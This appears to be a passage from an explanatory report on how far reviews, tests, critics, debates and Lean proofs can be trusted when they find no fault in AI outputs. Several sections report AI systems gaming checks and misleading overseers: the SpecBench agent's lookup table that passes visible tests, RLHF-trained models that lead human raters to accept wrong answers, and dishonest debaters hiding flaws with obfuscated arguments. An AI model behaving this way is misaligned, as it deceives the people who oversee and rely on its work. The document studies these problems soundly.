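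The gap was largest in a study of text. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised about changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. They then had three AI agents review the same changes with access to the whole project. The agents raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of these concerns. They tended to comment on structure, while human reviewers asked whether a statement was true, complete or still up to date.

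These percentages show how little an AI reviewer's silence can mean for questions it rarely raises. They are not sensitivities for faults in code, because instruction files are prose that no test suite can check, and a concern such as "do we need this rule?" is not always a fault.

### People as reviewers of AI-written code

People say they are warier of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. About 65 percent initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent who would block a human-written one. For AI-written changes, respondents also gave less weight to test coverage and more to working through critical cases themselves. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*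 (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when all the automated checks had passed.

Their caution is reasonable, since an AI system can produce code that looks right more easily than code that is right. But surveys record only what reviewers say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read Python code. People had written all of the code, but parts of it were labeled as written by an AI model. The practitioners spent up to 60 percent longer looking at the labeled code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. The code contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the practitioners found, so we don't know whether the extra time raised their sensitivity.

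Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them that an AI model had written it had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer's approval is therefore the weakest evidence of correctness for complex code, where faults are probably also most common.

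The research organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote each one. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that about half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests would not have been good enough to merge. Some of these patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style, so this share is not an estimate of how many were faulty. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, which a human developer would have had.

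The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. If we treat all of these as acceptable, the maintainers' false alarm rate was 32 percent. Their approval would then be evidence of quality only if they approved less than 68 percent of unacceptable patches. Strict reviewers let fewer faults through, but they also reject some good code, and those rejections don't make an approval stronger evidence of quality.

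In everyday work, a change may be approved without a real review. Yang and colleagues found that 72 percent of 2,870 changes involving instruction files received no substantive review. The lack of complaints about those changes is not evidence that they are free of faults, because nobody properly looked for any.

### Planting faults to measure sensitivity

A team needs code with known faults to measure how well its checks find faults. The usual way to get it is *mutation testing*, in which a program makes many copies of some code, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. The team then counts how many of these copies, called mutants, make at least one test fail.

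Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of at least 50 dollars. The code checks whether `total >= 50`, and there are two tests, one with an order of 80 dollars and one with an order of 20. Here are four mutants:

| Mutant | Order of 80 dollars | Order of 20 dollars | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total <= 50` | wrong | wrong | yes |
| `total == 50` | wrong | right | yes |
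| `total > 50` | right | right | no |
| `total >= 60` | right | right | no |

The tests catch two of the four mutants, so their estimated sensitivity is 50 percent. The other two go wrong for an order of exactly 50 dollars. A third test with that amount catches them and raises the estimate to 100 percent. If the shop accepts only whole dollars, the mutant `total > 49` would still pass because it behaves exactly like the original. Testers have to leave such mutants out of the count, or they will underestimate the sensitivity.

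Now suppose the shop meant 50 dollars after discounts, but the programmer used the total before discounts. The three tests catch every mutant in the table but miss this fault, because small changes to the code can't represent a misunderstanding of its purpose. The reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* had the same difficulty. They caught every textbook bug but not every violation of a professional convention.

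In 2024, OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, describes how contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as a reviewer would. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. This was an early sign that AI models could be useful reviewers, but the preference figure does not measure what share of bugs CriticGPT missed.

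Natural faults may also be harder to find because they have already survived other checks. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and that the tests and the reviewer each catch 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. A team that plants equal numbers of both kinds and gives the code straight to the reviewer will measure a sensitivity of 50 percent. In practice, the tests run first and remove most of the easy faults. Nine in ten of the remaining faults are hard, so the reviewer catches only 18 percent of all those that remain.

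If the probability of a fault is 30 percent before the checks, it falls to 14.9 percent after the code passes both, as in the earlier table for a sensitivity of either 0.9 or 0.1. A rater who trusts the measured sensitivity of 50 percent would expect 9.7 percent.

The team can avoid this mistake by running the tests on the planted faults first and giving the reviewer only the faults that the tests miss. Yu and colleagues applied the same filter when they kept only wrong fixes that had passed the original tests. Faults that users report after a release are also useful, because they got past every check in use. The team can show the faulty version to reviewers who have not seen the fix and count how many object.

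## AI answers that nobody has refuted

Raters cannot run tests on many AI answers as they can on code. If a rater asks whether a drug has ever caused a rare disorder, or why an iceberg melts as it does, they can search for sources that contradict the answer or ask a critic, either a person or a second AI model, to look for flaws. If neither finds a problem, the rater will probably accept the answer. Finding no problem is good evidence for the answer only if the search or the critic would probably have exposed a wrong one.

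### When the answer is "no"

Sometimes the AI system itself makes the inference from absence. It looks through a list, doesn't find what the user asked about, and answers "no". As with the train timetable, whether it should do so depends on whether the list is complete.

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CROWN-QA to test whether AI models can tell when missing evidence justifies answering "no". One question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model is given a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the correct answer is "no". If the same titles are only the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the complete index of the main track alone, the correct answer is "unknown".

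The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 of these pairs, based on invented records such as student transcripts, grant rules and lists of medical contraindications. The question and the listed facts are the same within each pair, but only one record covers everything the question asks about. A model that always answers "no", or always "unknown", therefore gets exactly one answer right in every pair.

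Min and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B (about 9 billion parameters), Gemma-4-12B (about 12 billion), and Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest class. The strongest models of 2026 may do much better. The table shows the results when the prompt did not explain the rule.

| Model | Said "no" when the record did not cover the question | Said "unknown" when it did | A "no" multiplies the odds that the record covers the question by |
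|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 1.3 |

Half of the records covered the question, so about a third of the "no" answers from Qwen and Haiku and 43 percent of Gemma's were unwarranted. An unwarranted "no" can still be true, but the user can't tell from the answer whether the record supported it.

The models did worst when the type of source was the only sign that a record was partial. Qwen recognized 25 percent of these records as partial, Haiku 13 percent and Gemma none. The models recognized 87 to 100 percent of the matching complete records, but mostly because they treated nearly every record of either kind as complete.

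Better prompts improved the models' answers overall, but not on implicitly partial records. When Min and colleagues explained the rule to Qwen and had it check its own answer, its unwarranted "no" answers fell from 37 to 9 percent, but its unwarranted "unknown" answers rose from 22 to 42 percent. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better, raising the share of pairs with both answers right from 43 to 68 percent for Qwen, from 48 to 80 percent for Haiku and from 23 to 71 percent for Gemma. But with this prompt, Qwen, Haiku and Gemma still recognized only 16, 22 and 7 percent of the implicitly partial records. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them, which fairly describes the results on partial records but understates the overall improvement.

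A smaller test used real conference proceedings and drug labels. Given a partial list of real paper titles and a plain prompt, Gemma answered "no" 99 percent of the time, Haiku 80 percent, and Qwen only 26 percent. But Qwen also refused to answer "no" for 65 percent of the complete lists.

The benchmark accepts only "no" or "unknown" as an answer, but sometimes neither is the best one, because an incomplete source can still be strong evidence. If such a title was already unlikely to exist and a keyword search would usually have listed it, a helpful assistant would answer "almost certainly not" and mention that it had seen only search results.

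### Searches that never ran

An AI agent may also report finding nothing when its search actually failed. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes an agent that assumes a facility has no capacity because the database timed out. Song proposes that agents label each piece of evidence they need as found, as an empty match (the search worked but found nothing), as a lookup error or as out of date, and that they never treat an error as a zero or a "no". Whether an empty match counts as a "no" depends on what the source covers. Song offers this as a rule for designing agents and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

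A report of "nothing found" is more informative if the agent also says whether the search ran. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. A search that runs finds a contradiction for nine in ten wrong answers and for no right ones, but one search in five fails to run. If the agent reports "nothing found" both when the search finds no contradiction and when it fails to run, the probability that the answer is wrong falls to 10.7 percent. If the agent reports these outcomes separately, the rater knows that the probability is 4.1 percent when the search ran and found nothing, and still 30 percent when it failed to run.

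A failed search can even be evidence for the thing the agent was looking for. Another of Song's examples is an agent that diagnoses "no outage" because it cannot reach the monitoring data. Suppose 5 percent of reported problems are outages, half of all outages also cut off the monitoring data, and the data are unreachable 2 percent of the time when there is no outage. When the agent can't reach the data, the probability of an outage rises from 5 to 57 percent.

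### Few flaws or hidden ones

If a critic reads an argument carefully and finds no flaw, the argument may be sound, or its flaws may be hard to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) analyze a similar problem in physics, which is whether the failure to find an alternative to a theory can support that theory. Some physicists trust string theory, which present-day experiments cannot test, partly because years of work have produced no alternative.

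The two unknowns in their model are the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has thought of, and how difficult they are to find, which depends partly on the scientists' abilities and resources. The more alternatives there are, the more likely scientists are to find one, and the less likely their existing theory is to be right. Greater difficulty makes them less likely to find an alternative. The model assumes that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, and that failing to find one affects the probability that the theory is right only through what it implies about that number.

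Dawid and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the failure raises the probability that the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations. This holds even for someone who suspects, but is not certain, that there are infinitely many alternatives. The proof also requires that the person be unsure how many alternatives there are, and that the number affect both the search and the theory's chances.

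The same model works for a critic if we replace alternatives with flaws. If an argument has k flaws and the critic finds each independently with probability s, the critic finds none with probability (1 − s)^k. In the table, the argument has a 70 percent chance of having no flaws, a 20 percent chance of having one and a 10 percent chance of having five.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of missing a single flaw | Chance of missing all five | Chance that the argument is flawed if the critic finds nothing |
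|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 25.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 29.5% |

As flaws get harder to find, the critic's failure to find any becomes almost no evidence that the argument is sound. That failure is also stronger evidence against many flaws than against one. In the top row, the argument is very unlikely to have five flaws, and almost all of the remaining risk is that it has one.

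A rater rarely knows how hard the flaws are to find. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard, which can weaken the support for the theory. Suppose the chance of finding each flaw is equally likely to be 60 percent or 1 percent. When the critic finds nothing, the probability that the argument is flawed falls from 30 to 21 percent, while the probability that any flaws are hard to find rises from 50 to 56 percent.

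The second effect is larger when the conclusion is surprising. If the argument initially has a 90 percent chance of being flawed, with one flaw still twice as likely as five, finding no flaw raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 10 to 15 percent, but raises the probability that the flaws are hard to find from 50 to 74 percent. A rater who can't find a mistake in an impressive proof of a very surprising claim should therefore conclude that it probably contains one that is hard to find.

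For AI answers, the doubtful assumption is that how hard flaws are to find is independent of how many there are. The flaws that remain after an author's own checks tend to be hard to find, as with code that has passed its tests. Training that rewards answers for persuading raters could have the same effect. If every flawed argument has only flaws that a critic finds 1 percent of the time, the last row of the table applies, no matter how good the critic is at finding ordinary mistakes.

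### No reason for it either

*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) applies the same mathematics to the claim that having no good argument for a hypothesis is a reason to reject it. The unknown is now the number of good arguments for the hypothesis, including undiscovered ones. The more there are, the more probable the hypothesis is and the more likely someone is to have found one. Failing to find any therefore makes the hypothesis less probable.

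AI answers that nobody has refuted face the same objection as the medieval proof of God's existence, that there may be no good argument for them either. Eva and Hartmann agree that a person who considers only the lack of arguments on one side is usually ignoring relevant evidence. They allow exceptions where the person has no view about what arguments might exist on the other side. The philosopher N. R. Hanson, whose case against God's existence they discuss, thought that claims of existence are always an exception. On his view, the only proof that green goblins don't exist is that there is no good reason to think they do.

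A rater who accepts an answer because nothing contradicts it can make the same mistake. Suppose an AI system's claim about an obscure subject has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the sources on that subject are never mistaken. A search will find a supporting source half the time if the claim is true, but a contradicting source only one time in five if it is false, because few people bother to refute obscure claims.

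A rater who knows only that the search found no contradiction should lower the probability of an error from 30 to 25.5 percent. But if the search found no support either, the probability rises to 41 percent, because the search would have been more likely to find support if the claim were true. Most invented references have neither contradiction nor support. Nobody has published a denial that the cited paper exists, but a real paper would almost certainly appear in a library catalog or on the journal's website.

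### Debates about a flaw that nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *AI debate* as a way for people to judge answers that are too complex for them to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each attacking the weakest part of the other's case, until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a human judge to settle. If this works, a flawed argument will lose because the opponent will find the flaw.

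Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report that experiments with human debaters exposed a problem with this plan. On every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could apparently build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

One example is a debate over whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. This 617-digit number is known to be composite, although nobody knows its factors. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number has factors, and also proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range into smaller ones, and nearly every small range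 the judge checks will contain no factor.

A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that ordinary arguments can work the same way. The dishonest debater looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. By assuming many such claims, the debater can probably derive the wrong answer. Some of the claims are false, but the debater doesn't know which ones, and even an honest, capable opponent may be unable to identify them.

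They conclude that we can trust an argument when random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it could fail only if it had many flaws. Suppose a judge checks 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single wrong step would ruin the conclusion, the judge has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion would fail only if a quarter of the steps were wrong, the judge has a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one wrong step in a failed argument, so finding none is excellent evidence that the argument hasn't failed.

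### Making the doubt count

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of AI debate so that an opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks one whose probability it labels too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gains points when its labels are correct.

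If one of ten small claims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, an argument survived if nobody could find its flaw, but here the prover has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power, as long as the prover divides each claim into only a few parts. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each small claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

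The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If barely half find it effective, one mistaken study could reverse the conclusion. The protocol rejects such fragile arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

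The proof itself once had an undetected flaw. The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors later found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. The second system now either objects that the argument is too fragile or picks one of the smaller claims to examine. Suppose the first system says that 66 of 99 papers support its conclusion, when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so a randomly chosen one has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten random choices would all miss it only about 5 percent of the time. If the first system had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false example could be enough to make the conclusion wrong, and ten random choices would miss it 80 percent of the time.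 The second system can win against that argument by objecting that it is too fragile.

The chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and the claims go five levels deep, one run of the debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. It takes about 3,100 runs to be 95 percent sure of catching it. If each claim branches into 99 at the next level, checking everything would mean examining more than nine billion claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do substantially better.

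These theorems tell a rater when surviving a debate is good evidence, but they assume that the human judges the final claim correctly.

### How well judges and critics do in practice

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a total of 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

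Debate raised raters' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help; accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. A rater who has heard only the case for an answer should therefore not be very reassured by failing to refute it. But even with debate, accuracy was not far above chance. If two statements are equally probable beforehand and a rater who is right 57.6 percent of the time picks one, that statement is still only 57.6 percent probable.

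The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The debates were short, and nobody had trained the debaters for the task, so the experiment tests a simple form of debate rather than the protocols with proven guarantees.

A single critic takes fewer resources than a debate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. An AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points a given human reviewer had raised, about the same share as a second human reviewer (25.8 percent). GPT-5.2's criticisms were more often correct, significant and well supported than those of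 the best human reviewer for each paper.

An AI critic can be as useful as another expert, but if either one doesn't mention a particular problem, that is little evidence that the problem doesn't exist. AI reviewers omit almost three-quarters of the points a human reviewer would raise. This is partly because Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to list at most five criticisms per paper, so a reviewer may notice a sixth problem and leave it out.

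Adding more AI critics helps less than adding more people. On a separate measure of overlap between two reviewers' criticisms, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21 percent and pairs of humans 3 percent. The AI reviewers also shared some weaknesses, such as limited knowledge of the methods in particular subfields. But about a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human had raised, so a panel with both kinds of reviewer is less likely to miss a flaw.

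### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, raters can use a much better critic, the Lean kernel. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The kernel is the small program that checks them, and it rejects any proof with a step that does not follow, however long the proof or well hidden the flaw. Its sensitivity to gaps in a proof is close to 1, so its acceptance is nearly conclusive evidence that the formal statement is true.

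Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how much a computer can find that human readers missed. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff.

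The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The Lean proof establishes the theorem in a different way, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

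For decades, nobody had refuted the classification. This turned out to be good evidence that the theorem was true but poor evidence that every published step was right. Mathematicians who use a theorem would probably notice if it led to contradictions, but a gap in the proof of a true theorem doesn't produce any. So a rater who accepts an unrefuted argument should be clear about whether the evidence supports the argument or only its conclusion.

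Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

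A mistake that makes the statement false does no lasting harm, because nobody can prove it and the failure will reveal the problem. It is more dangerous to make the statement too easy by mistake. If someone accidentally restricted Fermat's theorem to exponents divisible by four, a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago, Lean would accept the proof.

The same difference matters for the classification. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which belong to no infinite family. Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so broad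 that it let in extra groups, the statement would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. A rater who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem was checked would be wrong about 13 percent of the 290 papers, though not because of any error in Lean.

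The check also has to run. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided a 96-core machine, on which the code compiled.

Even the kernel can have bugs, and in 2026 Lean's developers reported one that affected its reliability. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, guards against several of these problems. It checks a proof against a separately written statement and allows only approved axioms, so that an AI system can't assume what it was supposed to prove. It can also run a second kernel, which is unlikely to have the same bug as the first. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but for the classification that means reading 5,600 lines instead of 43 million.

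## Outputs selected or trained to pass the check

Lean's kernel accepts almost no broken proofs, so a proof that passes on the thousandth attempt is about as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. With ordinary checks, a pass after many attempts is less trustworthy. Suppose a test suite misses one wrong program in five, and an AI system keeps rewriting a program until the suite passes. Any wrong program that then reaches the rater is one the suite missed.

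This suite would have a sensitivity of 80 percent if measured on ordinary faults, but its sensitivity is 0 on the programs the rater receives. Running it again gives no new evidence, just as clean snow is no evidence that bears are absent when a friend covers every track. The rater can still learn something from how the program came to pass the tests.

### Retrying until a check passes

Suppose half of an AI system's tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt is correct with probability 0.8 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. The check passes every correct output and 20 percent of wrong ones. The system makes independent attempts at each task until an output passes, then returns that output.

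An attempt at an easy task passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. An attempt at a hard one passes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.24. With 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, 420 + 120 = 540 first attempts pass. Of these, 400 + 25 = 425, or 79 percent, are correct.

A task reaches the fifth attempt only if the first four fail, which has a probability of 0.16^4, or 0.00066, for an easy task and 0.76^4, or 0.334, for a hard one. On average, 0.3 easy tasks and 167 hard ones get that far. About 40 of them pass on the fifth attempt, but only 8.6 of those outputs (21 percent) are correct.

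| Attempt on which the output first passes | Outputs that pass | Correct outputs among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 425 | 79% |
| 2 | 158 | 83 | 52% |
| 3 | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| 4 | 54 | 13 | 23% |
| 5 | 40 | 9 | 21% |

The check is as good on the fifth attempt as on the first, since a pass always divides the odds of an error by five. But the prior probability of an error rises from 57.5 percent on the first attempt to about 95 percent after four failures, because nearly all the tasks still open are hard.

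The number of attempts is therefore evidence of how hard the task is, and a rater who doesn't already know the difficulty needs it. If the system retries without limit and reports only that the check passed, the rater should think the output 58 percent likely to be correct. That is much too low for an output that passed on the first attempt and much too high for one that took five. A rater who already knows that the task is hard learns nothing from the count, since a passing output is then correct 21 percent of the time (0.05 / 0.24), whichever attempt produced it.

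Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, they had AI models attempt the short Python exercises in the HumanEval benchmark at least 200 times each. They used the benchmark's own tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The more attempts a model needed, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed, because models solved the easy exercises early. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

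Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a system should stop making new attempts. In the table above, the second attempt adds 83 correct outputs and 75 wrong ones, but the third adds 25 correct and 55 wrong. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

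Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what retrying can achieve. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes, and a the probability that it is correct and passes. With N attempts at a task, the system delivers a correct output with probability

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and a/s is the share of passing outputs that are correct. More attempts raise only the bracketed term, so on the hard tasks above, even unlimited retries end with a correct output only 21 percent of the time.

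Selecting outputs or retrying until they pass a check can still improve them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an AI judge picked the best of several answers, and a separate grader scored the chosen answers 7.8 points higher than single answers when there were four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. The grader was also an AI model, so it may have shared some of the judge's biases. Agents in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) retried tasks until they passed checks the agents had designed, and the share of tasks solved rose by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points, although those checks passed between 13 and 53 percent of failed attempts. But once a system has used a judge's approval to select an output, that approval is no further evidence that the output is correct.

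Selection can also discard better work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to write a compiler for the C programming language. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53 percent on the tests the agent could see and 43 percent on hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored results, scoring 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 on the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

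### Measuring a check on the wrong faults

The share of errors that a check misses depends on their source. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but Iyengar found that they passed 31 percent of the wrong programs written by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A team that measured the tests' sensitivity on Vicuna-7B's errors would expect them to catch 98.5 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but they would catch only 69 percent.

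This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' report of more false passes from weaker models, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a weak model gets 10 percent of its programs right and a strong one gets 90 percent right, then at Iyengar's rates about 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer errors, even though its errors are harder to catch.

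A judge can also score accurately across a mixture of tasks yet choose poorly between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with a stronger model's in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each. The correlation was 0.70 over all the answers but only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt. The lower figure is the relevant one for a system that picks one answer per prompt. Both figures are rough because the pilot used so few prompts.

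Agents that write their own tests have a similar problem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built software in stages, and each stage was scored with hidden tests. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time. If an earlier stage had failed, the rate fell to 24.5 percent. Earlier failures are a warning here too, although the rate fell partly because the agents kept building on faulty code.

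Those passes were informative mostly because they reflected the difficulty of the stage. Where runs of the same stage ended differently, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9 percent if the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9 percent if they had failed. Some of the agents' tests checked the right behavior but expected the wrong result.

### Training on a rater's approval

Retrying until an output passes the check only selects among errors the system already makes. Training can make the errors that pass more common, which raises the miss rate itself.

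Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects human raters. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from a model that predicted human judgments, either of such arguments or of chatbot answers in general. The second model's reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

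Thirty-five paid readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
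| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the wrong programs could now pass all of those tests, even though the model had never seen the tests. If the raters approved 90 percent of correct programs, their approval reduced the odds of an error by a factor of 3.0 before training and only 1.9 afterward.

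In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the code behind this study. In the question task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so training could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being true. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

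They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, but did not rerun it. Their result does not show how often ordinary training misleads people, but it suggests that the danger is greatest when whatever gives the reward cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds weaker evidence from another setting. After training on feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

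Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. A small model answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so it got 21 percent right. The same model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training favored the answers it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent.

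The judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before the training and 91 percent after it. These rates imply that the judge's approval raised the probability that an answer was correct from 21 to 28 percent before the training, but only from 20 to about 21 percent after it. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

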